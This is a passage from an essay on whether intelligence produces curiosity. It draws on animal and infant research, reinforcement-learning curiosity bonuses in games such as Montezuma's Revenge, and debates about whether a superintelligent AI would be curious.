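The researchers also measured how each orangutan reacted to an unfamiliar person. Those that were more interested in people explored the relevant parts more. The researchers suggest that contact with people makes orangutans more motivated to explore, and that exploring helps them solve problems by teaching them how things work. For instance, an orangutan could learn how long the curved channel was by poking a finger into it.

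But the causation could also run the other way. An orangutan that already understood something about tubes and sticks would concentrate on the channels because it could see they mattered, so the 36% figure may partly reflect understanding. The study of 61 orangutans is better on this point because it measured curiosity and problem-solving with different tasks.

An intelligence test requires the animal to take part. A highly intelligent orangutan that won't go near the apparatus gets the same score as one that can't work it out, so curiosity could raise scores without raising intelligence. The correlation that Damerius and colleagues found would be expected whether curiosity improves intelligence, intelligence increases curiosity, or curious apes merely try harder on tests.

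*Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* compared 33 zoo orangutans from the two main species on seven tasks, and the odds of success were more than six times as high for Sumatran orangutans as for Bornean ones. Yet wild orangutans of both species were extremely wary of the objects in the canopy, so if Sumatran orangutans really are cleverer, it doesn't seem to make them much bolder. This is a weak argument, though, because the study of 103 orangutans found no difference in problem-solving between the species.

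### Infants, children and adults

Human infants are curious long before they can do most of what we call intelligent. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed sequences of events to infants aged seven and eight months and measured when they looked away. To work out how predictable each event was, they used a mathematical model of an ideal learner that had seen the same sequence. If the model gave an event probability p, its complexity was

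complexity = −log p.

With logarithms to base 2, an event that the learner gives a 1 in 2 chance has a complexity of 1, and an event with a 1 in 64 chance has a complexity of 6. Infants were most likely to look away when the complexity was very low or very high. This resembles the finding that adults were most curious about trivia questions when they were about half sure of the answer, but the infant result doesn't depend on anyone reporting how sure they are.

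Looking is weaker evidence of curiosity than giving something up, and an infant might look away from a very complex event because it is tiring. Kidd and colleagues describe the effect as one of attention, which saves infants from wasting effort on what they already know or can't learn. Still, the effect suggests how intelligence could change what a creature is curious about. The probability p depends on what the learner has seen and what it can work out. A cleverer infant might find a pattern in events that seem random to others, and so keep watching. It would also get bored sooner with simple patterns. So intelligence shifts the range of things an infant finds interesting as well as widening it, and a cleverer infant needn't be more curious overall.

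There is some evidence that more curious children do better on later tests. *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* reports a link between curiosity in infancy and cognitive capacity in early childhood. The best-known study of this kind is by Raine and colleagues (2002). They rated 1,795 three-year-olds in Mauritius for stimulation seeking, which includes sociability as well as exploration, and tested them again at eleven. The children who had sought the most stimulation scored 12 IQ points higher than those who had sought the least. Raine and colleagues suggest that children who seek stimulation create a more stimulating environment for themselves, which helps their minds develop.

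That is plausible, and the curiosity did come first. But an attentive family might both encourage a child to explore at three and help it do well on a test at eleven. Friendliness towards strangers could also matter, since a child who is at ease with an examiner will probably get a better score.

Von Stumm and Ackerman (2013) combined 112 studies of curiosity and related traits in adults, such as enjoying difficult thinking. The correlation with measures of intellect averaged about .3, which means that differences in one account for about 9% (.3 squared) of the differences in the other. Many people could therefore be high in one and low in the other. The measures of intellect included general knowledge and academic results, which depend on how much someone has chosen to learn. People who like finding things out would score higher on these even if they had no special talent for reasoning.

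All of these correlations concern curiosity as a trait, and nearly everyone in the studies can be curious about something. The correlations can therefore show that intelligence and curiosity go together to some extent among people, but not that a creature far below the human range of intelligence would lack curiosity.

### Does intelligence create the motive?

Intelligence plausibly at least strengthens curiosity. Clever creatures learn faster, so if learning is rewarding, a clever child will get more reward from an hour with a book than a slower child and will be keener to open the next one. This would help explain the correlations between intelligence and curiosity in people, and it fits Erdemli and colleagues' idea that people are more curious about a gap in their knowledge when they feel able to cope with it.

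But the argument assumes that learning is already rewarding. If a creature got no reward from learning, learning faster would only help it get other things it wanted, such as food. Intelligence could therefore greatly increase curiosity in creatures that already have some, without creating it in those that don't.

Perhaps a highly intelligent creature could reason its way to curiosity. It could notice that information is often useful and decide to collect it. At first, it would value information only for its usefulness, which isn't curiosity in the strict sense, and it would have no reason to seek information that it knew to be useless. It might later value information for its own sake, as people sometimes do with things they first wanted as a means. A miser starts by wanting money for what it buys and ends up wanting it for itself, and a student who reads history only to pass an exam may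 come to love it. But people enjoy learning from infancy, so the student may just have found a new subject to enjoy.

Natural selection may also explain why exploring and intelligence go together in primates. An animal that can learn many skills benefits more from exploring than one whose behaviour is mostly fixed at birth, so great apes may have evolved both the ability to learn and a strong urge to explore. Exploring and intelligence would then go together across species even if neither caused the other in any individual animal. If this is right, we shouldn't expect something that became intelligent without the same selection to have this urge, unless something else produced it.

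## Machines that are rewarded for learning, and machines that are not

Natural selection may have given clever animals their urge to explore, but engineers choose what a computer program is rewarded for. Since the early 1990s, some have rewarded programs for finding things out. Others have built programs that are rewarded only for winning. Comparing the two kinds shows what a reward for learning adds to a program's abilities, but it is harder to tell whether that reward makes the program curious.

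### How a curiosity bonus works

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent observes its environment at each step and chooses an action, following a rule called its policy. The environment changes, and the agent may receive a reward, which is a number, such as points in a game. Training adjusts the policy to make actions that led to reward more likely. Because a reward may come long after the action that made it possible, many agents also learn values, which are estimates of how much reward is still to come. Nagel gives the example of a chess move that makes checkmate possible two moves later. The move earns no reward itself, but it acquires a high value because wins tend to follow it.

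An agent can't learn from a reward it has never received. The usual solution is to make it act randomly now and then, which works if the first reward is close by. The first reward is far away in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to get past ladders, ropes and a skull to reach a key that earns the first points. According to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps.

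A curiosity bonus gives the agent something to learn from in the meantime. At every step,

total reward = reward from the environment + bonus.

The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has been in the same situation. On the nth visit it might be 1/√n, which is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. But in a video game the exact same screen rarely appears twice, so counting visits doesn't help much, and many engineers reward prediction error instead.

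Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, gave their agent a model that predicts what will come next, given the current screen and the agent's action. The model doesn't predict the next screen itself but a list of numbers, called features, that summarises it. If φ is the actual list and φ̂ is the predicted one, then

bonus = (η/2) × ‖φ̂ − φ‖²,

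where η is a constant and ‖φ̂ − φ‖² is the squared error, which means the differences between the predicted and actual numbers, squared and added up. The worse the prediction, the bigger the bonus.

Much depends on which features the model has to predict. An agent that had to predict every pixel would keep watching leaves move in a breeze, because it could never work out where each leaf would go. So Pathak and colleagues trained another network to predict, from two successive screens, which action the agent had taken between them. The leaves don't help with that prediction, so the features need not include them.

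Pathak and colleagues tested the bonus in a nine-room maze from the game Doom, where the only other reward was for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest by the shortest route, it learned to reach the vest every time with the bonus and never without it. From 350 steps away, it succeeded in 66% of runs with the bonus (probably two out of three, since they ran each agent three times) and in none without it. They also replaced the bonus with random numbers, and none of those agents reached the vest, so the benefit came from rewarding prediction error and not just from the extra reward.

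### The coin and the noisy television

Prediction error is an unreliable sign that there is something to learn. Suppose an agent can watch either a fair coin or a lamp that always comes on. For the coin, it predicts a number between 0 (tails) and 1 (heads). Its best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 however the coin lands. For the lamp, where 1 means it comes on, the agent's predictions might improve from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.9, which lowers its squared error from 0.25 to 0.04 to 0.01.

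If the bonus is the squared prediction error, the agent soon gets almost nothing from watching the lamp, but it gets 0.25 from every coin flip, however long it watches. It therefore does best by watching the coin, although it has nothing left to learn about it. Its average error can't fall further, because no prediction of a fair coin is better than 0.5.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a solution in 1991, which was to reward the machine for learning progress, meaning how much its prediction error falls over time. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and others later developed this approach.

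| | First look | Second look | Third look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error bonus for the coin | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Error bonus for the lamp | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Progress bonus for the coin | – | 0 | 0 |
| Progress bonus for the lamp | – | 0.21 | 0.03 |

With a progress bonus, the agent gets nothing for watching the coin and should watch the lamp instead, but stop before long. The bonuses for the lamp add up to the total fall in error, so the agent can never get more than 0.25 from the lamp, however long it watches.

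Engineers call the problem with the coin the "noisy television", after Schmidhuber's example of a screen showing white noise. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested it in a nine-room maze with a reward only at the far end. The agent never reached the reward without a bonus, but with a prediction-error bonus it typically learned to reach it every time. When they added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel, agents learned drastically more slowly, though some eventually reached the reward consistently.

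One of the bonuses they tested used Pathak's features, which are supposed to leave out irrelevant noise. Those features had worked well in the Doom maze even when white noise covered 40% of the agent's view, but the agent couldn't affect that noise. Here, its own action changed the picture. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes this as giving the agent a remote control.

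The television also matters for Nagel's account, which holds that static is boring because it doesn't surprise anyone. For that to be true, surprise has to be something closer to an error that the creature can learn to correct. If surprise were simply squared error, curious animals should find static irresistible, because an agent predicting the dots makes a large error every time. Nagel adds that animals may avoid this problem partly because they can rarely produce random events.

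Rewarding progress is difficult because an agent can reduce its error by looking at something else. Nagel quotes a warning from Oudeyer and Kaplan about a robot that turns from a leaf in the wind to a white wall. Similarly, if an agent turned from the coin to a blank wall, its error would fall from 0.25 to 0. That would look like more progress than it ever made with the lamp, though it would have learned nothing. The agent therefore has to compare its errors in similar situations, and it is hard to decide which situations are similar. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues knew of no practical way to measure progress, but *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes a progress bonus that got an agent to score in Montezuma's Revenge.

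Another option is to train several models and reward the agent when their predictions disagree, as the survey *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (2022) explains. With enough experience, every model would give the coin a 0.5 chance of landing heads, so they would agree and the bonus would disappear. In an unfamiliar room, the models would still disagree, so the agent would still earn the bonus.

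Some rewards that a program generates for itself do not reward learning. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) examines several self-generated rewards, including one for spreading visits widely over the possible states of the environment. In a three-state example, the best strategy under that reward is to choose an uninformative source of randomness and stay there. An agent described as having "intrinsic motivation" therefore may not try to learn anything.

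### AlphaZero, MuZero and Montezuma's Revenge

Nagel uses two DeepMind programs to show that an agent can gain a lot of knowledge without curiosity, and that doing so is much easier in some environments than in others.

The first is AlphaZero, which *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced. It was given only the rules and began by playing random moves. Within 24 hours, it reached a superhuman level at chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go by playing against itself. In chess, its reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. AlphaZero tried moves whose outcomes were uncertain, but it got no reward for learning how they turned out.

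Chess suits an agent like this because the whole board is visible and the agent soon finds out whether it played well. Nagel notes that games average about 40 moves a side. Animals see only a small part of their surroundings, and food and mates are scarce. She argues that in such environments, an animal that gets some reward for learning will do better than one that learns nothing until its next meal.

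Her example of an incurious agent that fails is MuZero, AlphaZero's successor. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. They didn't give MuZero the rules, yet it matched AlphaZero at the board games, and its median score on 57 Atari games was about twenty times that of human testers. But in Montezuma's Revenge, where an average human scores 4,753, it scored zero after a million rounds of training.

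The way MuZero learns helps to explain its score of zero. Its model of a game only has to predict rewards, values and its own choice of moves. If the agent has never scored, predicting zero reward and value everywhere is perfectly accurate, and the model doesn't have to keep track of rooms or keys. An agent that had to predict the next screen would still make errors it could learn from.

But lack of curiosity can't be the whole explanation. Other agents without a curiosity bonus scored between 2,061 and 2,500 in the same comparison, so something else must have made MuZero worse. Comparing versions of one agent that differ only in the bonus is more informative. Two months after their study of the television, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) made this kind of comparison in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, using a standard learning method called PPO.

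They also invented a bonus that uses two networks. The first has fixed, random connections and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The second learns to predict that list, and its error is the agent's bonus. A given screen always produces the same list, so the second network has nothing random to predict, and its error is lower for screens like those the agent has seen before.

| Agent | Curiosity bonus | Average score in Montezuma's Revenge |
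|---|---|---|
| MuZero (Schrittwieser and colleagues) | None | 0 |
| PPO (Burda and colleagues) | None | 2,497 |
| PPO (Burda and colleagues) | Error in predicting the next screen's features | 400 |
| PPO (Burda and colleagues) | Error in copying a random network | 8,152 |
| Average human | – | 4,753 |

The new bonus more than tripled PPO's score, and the older type of bonus lowered it a lot. Burda and colleagues found that the agent with the older bonus was going back and forth between two rooms. They had made the game repeat some of the agent's actions at random, so the agent couldn't predict whether its next step near a doorway would take it through, and the doorway had the same effect as a noisy television.

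They also trained agents on the new bonus alone, with no reward for points. In four out of five runs of the best version, the best score was 6,700. Averages were lower, because an agent that has already picked up a key many times has no reason to do it again. This is good evidence that rewarding novelty can lead to useful skills, at least in a game where points come from reaching new places.

### Later agents

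These results date from 2017 to 2019, and engineers have since made progress both with and without a bonus. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) gives scores for Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. Without a curiosity bonus, Dreamer scored 1,852 in Montezuma's Revenge, and a newer version of PPO scored 2,368. Both scores are well above MuZero's zero but less than half the human average, and the record is over 1.2 million.

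An agent trained with the progress bonus from *Beyond Noisy-TVs* started scoring within 20 million steps, while one trained with Burda's random-network bonus took 50 million. A third agent, trained with another well-known bonus, scored nothing in 50 million steps, but the researchers had to rebuild that method themselves, and the agent may have needed more training.

An agent can also explore well without any bonus. Go-Explore keeps a list of places it has reached, returns to promising ones and continues from there. *TopoExplore* (2026) reports that one version of Go-Explore solved the first level of the game in 57.6 million frames, compared with nearly 2 billion in most of Burda's experiments. That version had an advantage because it could read the room number and the number of keys directly from the game. Even so, the result shows that engineers can make a program search thoroughly by giving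 it a good procedure, without making information rewarding.

Rewards from the game itself can trap an agent too. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a bug in a room with a torch and a rolling skull. If the player hits the skull's platform in a certain way while carrying a key, the key disappears and the player scores. A new key later appears in the first room, so an agent can repeat this forever without seeing the rest of the game. A curiosity bonus might help, because the loop would soon become familiar.

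### How little ability these agents have

AlphaZero and MuZero became superhuman at some games without any curiosity, but their skill is too narrow to count as high intelligence. The same design can learn several games, but the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

Agents with a bonus are more useful for studying how little intelligence curiosity needs. In their *Large-Scale Study*, Burda and colleagues trained agents whose only reward was prediction error in 54 environments, mostly Atari games. The agents scored higher than random play in 70% to 75% of the Atari games, depending on the features used for prediction. One trained on Super Mario Bros. reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When bonus-driven agents controlled both sides in Pong, their rallies became so long that the game's software broke down.

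The agents even learned to avoid dying, though they got no penalty for it, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict. In ordinary Pong, they learned to keep the ball bouncing rather than to win points. In a few games they did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues suggest that the bonus often leads to good scores because designers build games to reward players for seeing new things. The same agents might learn less that is useful in an environment not designed for exploring.

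These agents have almost no general ability. Pathak and colleagues trained one on the first level of Super Mario Bros., where it got more than 30% of the way through and learned to dodge or kill enemies. They then ran it on other levels without further training. It covered an average distance of 711 on the first level, 319 on the third, which looks similar, and only 32 on the second, which is set at night.

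These agents also find it difficult to plan ahead. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, the player must open two locked doors at the end. The level has six doors but only four keys, and each key works once, so the player must leave two easier doors shut. Burda and colleagues found that even their best agent rarely saved its keys, because opening the easier doors earned points immediately. A person who wondered what was behind the last two doors could work out that they needed to save two keys.

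If the agents are curious, curiosity requires very little intelligence. But a good memory for places and a method such as Go-Explore's can also produce thorough exploration, so thorough exploration isn't enough to show that the agents are curious.

### Is the bonus an affective state?

Nagel follows the custom in reinforcement learning of attributing mental states to artificial agents, and says that readers who object can treat the agents as models of creatures that have those states. But an agent can model curiosity without being curious.

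On the functional reading of "affective", there is a good case that an agent with a bonus has a simple form of curiosity. The bonus makes some outcomes more valuable to the agent than others. Because the bonus is measured in the same units as points, the agent trades one against the other, much as monkeys give up juice for information. The agent with the television, for example, put off reaching its goal to change channels. The bonus also leads the agent to inquire, in the broad sense that includes a rat sniffing a box.

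The bonus also usually fades. A key is worth as many points the thousandth time as the first, but the bonus for seeing it shrinks. The Gradient's *Artificial Curiosity as Moral Virtue* describes the reward for curiosity as short-lived because it disappears once the curiosity is satisfied. When Pathak and colleagues continued training their Mario agent on the third level, it reached an obstacle it couldn't pass and got almost no bonus from the part it already knew. Its average distance fell from 319 to 98, which they compare to boredom.

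The bonus doesn't always fade, though. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that some bonuses don't distinguish the agent's ignorance from randomness in the world, so they can persist in a noisy environment however familiar it becomes. No information will satisfy an agent stuck in front of a television showing random noise, so its state looks more like a compulsion than curiosity.

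The bonus that did best in Montezuma's Revenge fades as one network gets better at copying another. This copying teaches the agent nothing about how the game works, so the bonus measures only how unfamiliar the screen is. An agent with this bonus resembles a rat that likes new places and may or may not care about learning. A progress bonus comes closer to curiosity as Nagel describes it, because the agent gets it only when its predictions improve.

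If curiosity has to be felt, there is very little reason to think that any of these agents is curious. One argument that monkeys feel curiosity is that it shares brain circuits with thirst, which we already have reason to think they feel. This argument doesn't work for a game-playing agent, because we have no reason to think it feels any other state. The fact that the agent's bonus is only a number isn't enough to rule out feeling, since a neuron's activity can also be described with a number.

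The other main objection is that the bonus is a tool for training the agent, not one of the agent's motives. In Pathak's design, one part of the system calculates the bonus and another part, the policy, chooses actions. Training uses the bonus to adjust the policy. After training, engineers can delete the part that calculates the bonus, and the policy will act exactly as before.

The Mario agent that ran on new levels without further training was in this position. It kept going on the third level, although the bonus could no longer affect what it did. It seems more likely to have learned habits that depended on how the first level looked, such as when to jump, than to have acquired an urge to see new places, because it did very badly on the level set at night. It also couldn't lose interest, since it no longer learned anything. On Ross's account, acquiring information satisfies curiosity,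 but no amount of information would have changed this agent's behaviour.

Rewards train animals too. Dopamine neurons seem to help animals learn which actions are worth repeating, and nobody concludes from this that monkeys have no motives. But a monkey continues to learn while it explores, and so does an artificial agent during training. The best candidate for curiosity is therefore the whole system while it is still learning, including the bonus and the model that makes the predictions, and the finished policy is a much weaker candidate.

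Even during training, the bonus can't be the agent's desire to find out, because the agent receives it only after seeing something new. An estimate of future bonuses is a better match. Burda and colleagues gave their agents such an estimate, separate from the estimate of future points. It should be high where novelty has tended to follow, so it is somewhat forward-looking, as a desire is. In their design, though, it only helps to train the policy. The case that an agent has a motive of its own would be stronger if it consulted the estimate before choosing what to do.

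An agent that has finished training could also have such a motive. Engineers could train an agent with a memory in thousands of different environments, then stop the training, remove the bonus, and put the agent in a new environment with one pattern it could learn and another that changed at random. If it gave up points to study the learnable pattern, ignored the random one, and moved on once it could predict what came next, it would no longer be plausible that the bonus was only a training signal. Whether the agent felt anything would still be an open question.

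## Would greater machine intelligence bring curiosity with it?

Agents with a curiosity bonus have it because engineers chose to reward novelty or learning. The chatbots that Brainard wrote about in 2023 had no such bonus and had learned from large amounts of text and from human ratings of their answers. If systems like these became curious, their curiosity would need another source, and intelligence is the obvious candidate.

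### What curious animals can show

Brainard thinks it is no surprise if intelligence alone hasn't made machines curious. She argues that human curiosity doesn't appear to come from high intelligence, since other animals also look around for no particular reason.

Some animals are curious without being highly intelligent, so curiosity doesn't require high intelligence. High intelligence could still be enough to produce curiosity, just as measles causes fever even though fever can also occur without measles.

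Her claim about humans implies that curiosity doesn't require high intelligence, but it is also a claim about where human curiosity comes from. If she is right that people inherited their curiosity from much less intelligent ancestors, intelligence could still be another source of curiosity, just as measles can cause a fever even when a particular patient's fever comes from flu. We could easily miss this other source if every highly intelligent creature we had met was already curious for a different reason.

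Brainard concludes only that the absence of curiosity is "not surprising". She doesn't say that intelligence could never produce curiosity, and she denies that AI models have their limitations merely because they are artificial. But even that conclusion doesn't follow from the fact that less intelligent animals are curious. Many people have fevers without measles, but a doctor would still be surprised by a measles patient with a normal temperature.

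The animals can make an incurious machine *less* surprising, though. As a made-up example, suppose someone thinks it equally likely that high intelligence tends to bring curiosity and that it doesn't. If it does, they give a highly intelligent model a 10% chance of lacking curiosity anyway, and if it doesn't, a 90% chance. Overall, they expect an incurious model with probability 50%. Then they learn that rats and monkeys are curious. A simpler mechanism evidently exists, which people probably inherited, so there is less reason to think that intelligence produces curiosity too. If they now give that idea only a 20% chance, the probability of an incurious model rises to

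0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74.

This may be all Brainard needs for her modest conclusion, but it depends on how much the animals should change our minds.

To close the gap in her argument, Brainard could add the premise that whatever makes AI models more intelligent doesn't also give them a motive to find things out. That premise would be false if intelligence itself created the motive, perhaps by letting a system see how useful information is, or if the training that makes a model intelligent also happened to make it curious. Brainard excludes the second possibility by writing "merely", but nobody can make a model more intelligent without training it on something.

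### When it pays to find out

It is much easier to argue that intelligence brings *inquiry*. Suppose an agent can collect food from one of two sources each day. The known source yields 5 units a day. The unknown source yields either 0 units every day or 8 units every day, with equal chance, and the agent can find out which only by trying it.

On any single day, the unknown source pays 4 on average, which is less than 5. But suppose the agent has ten days left and tries it first. If it pays 8, the agent stays there and collects 80. If it pays nothing, the agent goes back to the known source for the other nine days and collects 45. The average is 62.5, against 50 for never trying it. With n days left, trying the unknown source first yields

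½ × 8n + ½ × 5(n − 1) = 6.5n − 2.5,

while staying with the known source yields 5n.

| Days left | Try the unknown source first | Stay with the known source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 10.5 | 10 |
| 5 | 30 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.5 | 50 |

Trying the unknown food source is worthwhile with two days left, but not on the last day. An agent that considered only today's food, or knew it would forget the result overnight, would never try it. Better foresight and memory can therefore lead an agent to investigate instead of staying put, without changing what it wants.

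The agent still wants only food. Suppose someone offers, on the evening of the last day, to tell it how much food the unknown source would have provided. A curious person might like to know, but the agent has no reason to listen and wouldn't give up any food for the answer. Experimenters run the same test when they offer a monkey information it can't use.

A more ambitious version of the argument is that an agent trained to get reward will learn to be curious if curiosity helps it get reward. A commenter on *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, an essay by the AI researcher Nate Soares, makes this argument, borrowing the slogan "Reward is enough" from the title of a 2021 paper by Silver and colleagues. The commenter says curiosity emerges only if the environment contains things that are new but not hopelessly unpredictable, and if the agent can remember what it finds,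 use it to get more reward, and live long enough for the gains to outweigh the effort of learning. The commenter thinks this explains why the young are more curious than the old. In the example of the two sources, the young are like the agent with ten days left, and the old are like the agent on its last day.

*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) reports that an agent trained only to get as much reward as possible, with no bonus for novelty and no random moves to make it try things, still consistently looked for information under three conditions, including memory. The researchers compare it to a child who plays hide-and-seek repeatedly and searches unfamiliar places because what she learns may help her catch more people in later rounds. They explicitly say that this is not intrinsic curiosity.

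So the experiment supports the claim that reward can produce inquiry, but not the claim that it produces curiosity in the strict sense. To support the second claim, we would need a reason to think the child, or the agent, would come to like finding things out even when it didn't help with the game.

### Which agents benefit from a liking for exploration?

Natural selection made exploring itself rewarding, so animals explore even if they can't calculate what exploring is worth. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, imitated this on a computer. They measured an agent's fitness by how much it ate in its lifetime and searched for the reward that would lead a learning agent to the highest fitness. The best reward depended on more than eating.

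In one experiment, the agent lived on a 6-by-6 grid with two boxes. Food in a closed box escaped unless the agent ate it as soon as it opened the box. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's life, and then every closed box held food for the next 10,000. The researchers compared 54,000 possible rewards. The best one favoured eating, but it also made opening a box slightly attractive to a hungry agent, which got −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. Agents with this reward played with the boxes while there was nothing to eat, and were ready when the food arrived.

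Another experiment used a 3-by-3 grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. Whenever the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors, and the agent couldn't see it without going there. The possible rewards had the form

reward = a × E + b × (1 − 1/c),

where E is 1 if the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. The second part is 0 for an action that the agent took one step ago, 0.9 after ten steps and 0.99 after a hundred. It therefore rewards the agent for doing things it hasn't done recently. The best weights the researchers found were a = 0.147 and b = 0.989.

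| Reward | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None, so the agent moves at random | 60.5 |
| For eating only | 1.1 |
| Mostly for actions not taken recently, with some for eating | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating did much worse than one that moved at random. It planned as if food would be where it had found food before, and got stuck. The added reward kept it moving through the corridors, even though its beliefs about the food's location were no more accurate.

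Something like curiosity helped this agent because it couldn't keep track of which corridors it had already checked, so the result doesn't show that a capable agent would need it. Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of such rewards is to compensate for an agent's limitations. They quote Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue similarly that an agent that fully understood how the world works would leave the most descendants if it cared only about having descendants, but that agents with less understanding do better if they also value things like eating and sex.

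Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested what happens as the limitation disappears. They used the same corridors, but let the agent see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. An agent that couldn't plan moved at random, so no reward made any difference. An agent that could plan eight steps ahead could find a route to the worm from anywhere. It behaved optimally when rewarded only for eating, and no added reward could improve on that. At planning depths in between, a reward for actions not taken recently helped a lot, sometimes at least as much as planning two steps further.

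When the worm was hidden again, an agent with the added reward ate about 75 worms per 1,000 steps. An agent with a better memory, which kept track of the places it had checked since its last meal, ate about 115.

Sorg and colleagues expect that in other settings too, the benefit of an added reward will rise and then fall as an agent becomes less limited. If they are right, greater intelligence should at some point make curiosity less useful, but that point may be a long way off. Planning eight steps ahead is enough on a 3-by-3 grid, but no planner can foresee everything that might matter in a chemistry laboratory. A machine could be far more intelligent than any person and still be limited enough to benefit from liking exploration.

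Animals are certainly limited enough to benefit from curiosity. Nagel quotes Gianluca Baldassarre, who wrote in 2011 that animals' learning mechanisms fail when there is a long delay between an action and its result. An animal is also unlikely to find a long chain of useful actions by trial and error, and it might never learn one if food were its only reward. An animal that enjoys exploring picks up skills and knowledge that it can combine later, when it needs them. Nagel adds that animals can't easily overcome the problem with delays, because they have to forget old lessons to keep up with a changing world.

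A good planner needs this help less. It can work out that a measurement today might prevent a failure next year, and take the measurement for that reason, even if it has never experienced such a failure. If Baldassarre is right about why animals need curiosity, something with enough foresight might not need it.

### Curious behaviour without curiosity

Soares argues in his essay that people confuse three things when they say a powerful AI would have to be curious: behaviour that is useful for figuring out the world, the drive that evolution used to make humans behave this way, and the enjoyment of curiosity for its own sake. An AI that wants to achieve something difficult will probably need the behaviour. It will have to notice when it is surprised or confused, and keep working until it has an explanation. But it doesn't follow that it will have the drive or value the enjoyment.

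Soares compares curiosity with the survival instinct. A robot that wants to fetch coffee has a reason to stay out of the road, because it can't fetch coffee if a lorry runs it over. It can act on this reason without fearing death. Similarly, an AI can investigate something because it expects the answer to be useful, without feeling curious.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an essay on the website for Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, extends the argument by claiming that a superintelligence could estimate the value of information directly, as we did with the two sources of food. It also answers the objection that nobody can calculate the value of a discovery they don't expect. For example, someone who digs up a patch of soil just because it looks odd may find buried treasure that a mind would miss if it investigated only when it could see the benefit.

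The essay replies that such a mind could learn from history that odd things sometimes turn out to be valuable for reasons nobody foresaw. It could then adopt a policy and adjust it as it learned more. For example, it might always investigate strange squawks from the bathroom, but dig up discoloured soil only when that took little effort. Human curiosity adjusts slowly and isn't always well directed. The essay's example is that people were long happy to accept Thor's anger as an explanation of lightning, while the much more useful mathematical explanation often bores students today.

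That seems right as an answer to the objection, but it makes the calculating mind look more like a curious one. A mind with limited time can't work out the value of every small investigation, so it would need a general readiness to look into odd things. If this readiness made odd things attractive without further calculation, it would be close to curiosity on the functional reading. But a pure calculator would drop an investigation as soon as it learned that it couldn't possibly help, and a curious person often wouldn't.

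The essay suggests that such a mind would see no point in choosing to become curious. It would already be investigating as much as was useful, and a liking for discovery might distract it with useless puzzles. The essay compares this to taking a pill that makes you love opening car doors. You already open them when you need to get in, and if you loved it you might stand in the car park opening and closing them. This is a good argument against adding curiosity to a mind that already calculates well, but it is less persuasive for a mind that has been using curiosity and might damage its ability to learn by removing it.

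Research on machine learning supports the worry about distraction. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* points out that a bonus changes what the agent is trying to achieve, so a permanent bonus may lead it away from the best solution to its task. Engineers can avoid this by shrinking the bonus over time. Greater foresight doesn't necessarily help an agent with a badly chosen bonus. In one example from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, a common bonus for rarely seen observations makes watching a device's random display more rewarding than inspecting the device if the agent looks far enough ahead.

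### How would the planner learn to plan?

Another commenter on Soares's essay grants that a superintelligence could plan its way to curious behaviour, but asks how it would become superintelligent. A system that is still learning can't yet work out what information is worth. Rewarding curiosity is an effective way to help it improve, so the commenter expects powerful minds to have a drive for curiosity unless developers work hard to prevent it.

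MuZero's failure to score in Montezuma's Revenge is the kind of problem the commenter has in mind. A curiosity bonus is one way for a machine to get past it, but the commenter who wrote about reward says that machines can also learn from people, who have already explored a great deal and recorded the results. A model can learn the result of an experiment by reading about it, without being curious enough to run it.

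Machines can also share what they learn. The same commenter imagines a fleet of robots, each committed to a different theory of how the world works. Each robot acts on its theory until it succeeds or is destroyed, and the survivors learn from the results. The fleet explores efficiently even though none of the robots is curious, and each is more like a fanatic. Animals can't copy one another's experience in this way, so each has to do much of its own exploring.

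Even a machine whose training involved a drive to explore might not keep that drive. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* suggests that an AI could replace the drive with a more efficient calculation once it was able to. But the essay allows that a language model might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people have. It calls pure calculation the most likely outcome for a superintelligence but doesn't claim it is guaranteed.

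It is hard to know how much weight to give this prediction. Humans are the only highly intelligent creatures whose history we can examine, and they kept their curiosity when they became able to calculate instead. But people couldn't edit their own motives, and a machine perhaps could.

### What language models do

Brainard denies that language models are curious, mainly on the grounds that they pursue nothing unless someone has told them to and that it doesn't matter to them whether they learn anything. She also cites an exchange with ChatGPT on 15 May 2023, in which she gave it an opportunity to show curiosity and it replied that it had no preferences of its own.

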